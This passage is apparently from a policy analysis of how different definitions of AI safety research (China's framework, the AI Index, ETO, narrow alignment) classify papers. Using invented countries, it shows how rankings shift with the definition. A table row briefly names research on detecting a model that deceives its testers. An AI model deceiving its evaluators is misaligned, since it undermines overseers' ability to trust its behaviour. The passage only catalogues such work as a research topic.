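| Making a chatbot refuse prohibited political questions | Uncertain (depends on what counts as harm) | Uncertain (needs a keyword such as "safety") | Uncertain (depends on whose values count) | In (illegal output) |
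| Finding out how a language model reaches an answer | In (explainability) | In (transparency) | Uncertain (depends on the purpose) | In (explainability) |
| Detecting a model that deceives its testers | In (monitoring and control) | Uncertain (needs a keyword such as "safety") | In (behaviour contrary to human intentions) | In (deception of evaluators) |

All six papers fit China's framework, but only the one on deception clearly fits the narrow definition. Four papers clearly fit ETO's definition, and a different set of four clearly fits the AI Index's.

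The paper on political content is the hardest to classify. ETO tells its annotators to assume that developers don't intend their systems to do anything "a reasonable third party would condemn", such as breaking the law. Some political content is illegal in China, so a method for blocking it could count as preventing a harmful side effect. An annotator in Washington might instead consider it censorship, unrelated to safety. ETO's definition doesn't specify which country's law or whose idea of harm applies.

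The narrow definition has a similar problem. A model that refuses forbidden questions does what its developer wants, but perhaps not what its users want. Researchers disagree about whose intentions alignment should serve, and they would need to settle that before they could classify the paper.

#### How the ranking changes

Suppose that three invented countries publish these numbers of papers on the six subjects.

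| Subject | Arden | Belmar | Corin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign attacks | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Biased credit scoring | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Privacy-preserving training | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Prohibited political content | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreting language models | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Deceptive models | 5 | 10 | 30 |

Counting only the subjects marked "in" gives four different orders.

| Definition | Arden | Belmar | Corin | Order |
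|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's framework | 165 | 135 | 95 | Arden, Belmar, Corin |
| AI Index | 110 | 125 | 65 | Belmar, Arden, Corin |
| ETO | 75 | 115 | 90 | Belmar, Corin, Arden |
| Narrow alignment | 5 | 10 | 30 | Corin, Belmar, Arden |

Each of the three countries comes first under at least one of the four definitions, even though the papers they have produced stay the same. It is unclear whether papers on political content should also count, but if they do, Arden gains 50 papers and comes first under all four.

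Real differences between countries are probably less extreme than this. There seems to be no published count based on China's framework, and no good estimate of how many Chinese papers deal with prohibited political content. But China would have an advantage under such a count even without those papers. The framework covers invented facts, poor data labelling and unreliable computing equipment as well as the subjects in the table. Counting papers on all of these would include much of ordinary AI research, where China is already well ahead of the United States.

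### Do researchers follow the official vocabulary?

Some Chinese researchers use their regulators' risk categories, and those who want to influence regulators have an obvious reason to do so. Like TC260, 贾 and colleagues divide the risks of language models into inherent and application risks. They analyse real incidents using both AI and human experts, and grade each type of risk as high, medium or low with a scoring method borrowed from cybersecurity.

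But official priorities are a poor guide to what a country publishes. The United States and the United Kingdom have the most papers in *Whose fairness?*, although neither country's AI institute focuses on bias. Some of the papers may predate the institutes' new names, so a later count could show an effect. Still, universities choose most of their own research subjects, and renaming one government institute is unlikely to change many of those choices.

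Political content is prominent in China's official documents, but none of the 12 papers in Concordia's spring 2026 newsletter seems to be mainly about it. However, Concordia looks for research on frontier risks, so its selection can't show how common work on political content is.

Scientists from different countries can also agree on a short list of dangers more easily than governments can. In April 2026, the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London. The participants signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). They warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree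 about AI's risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised", The Standard reported.
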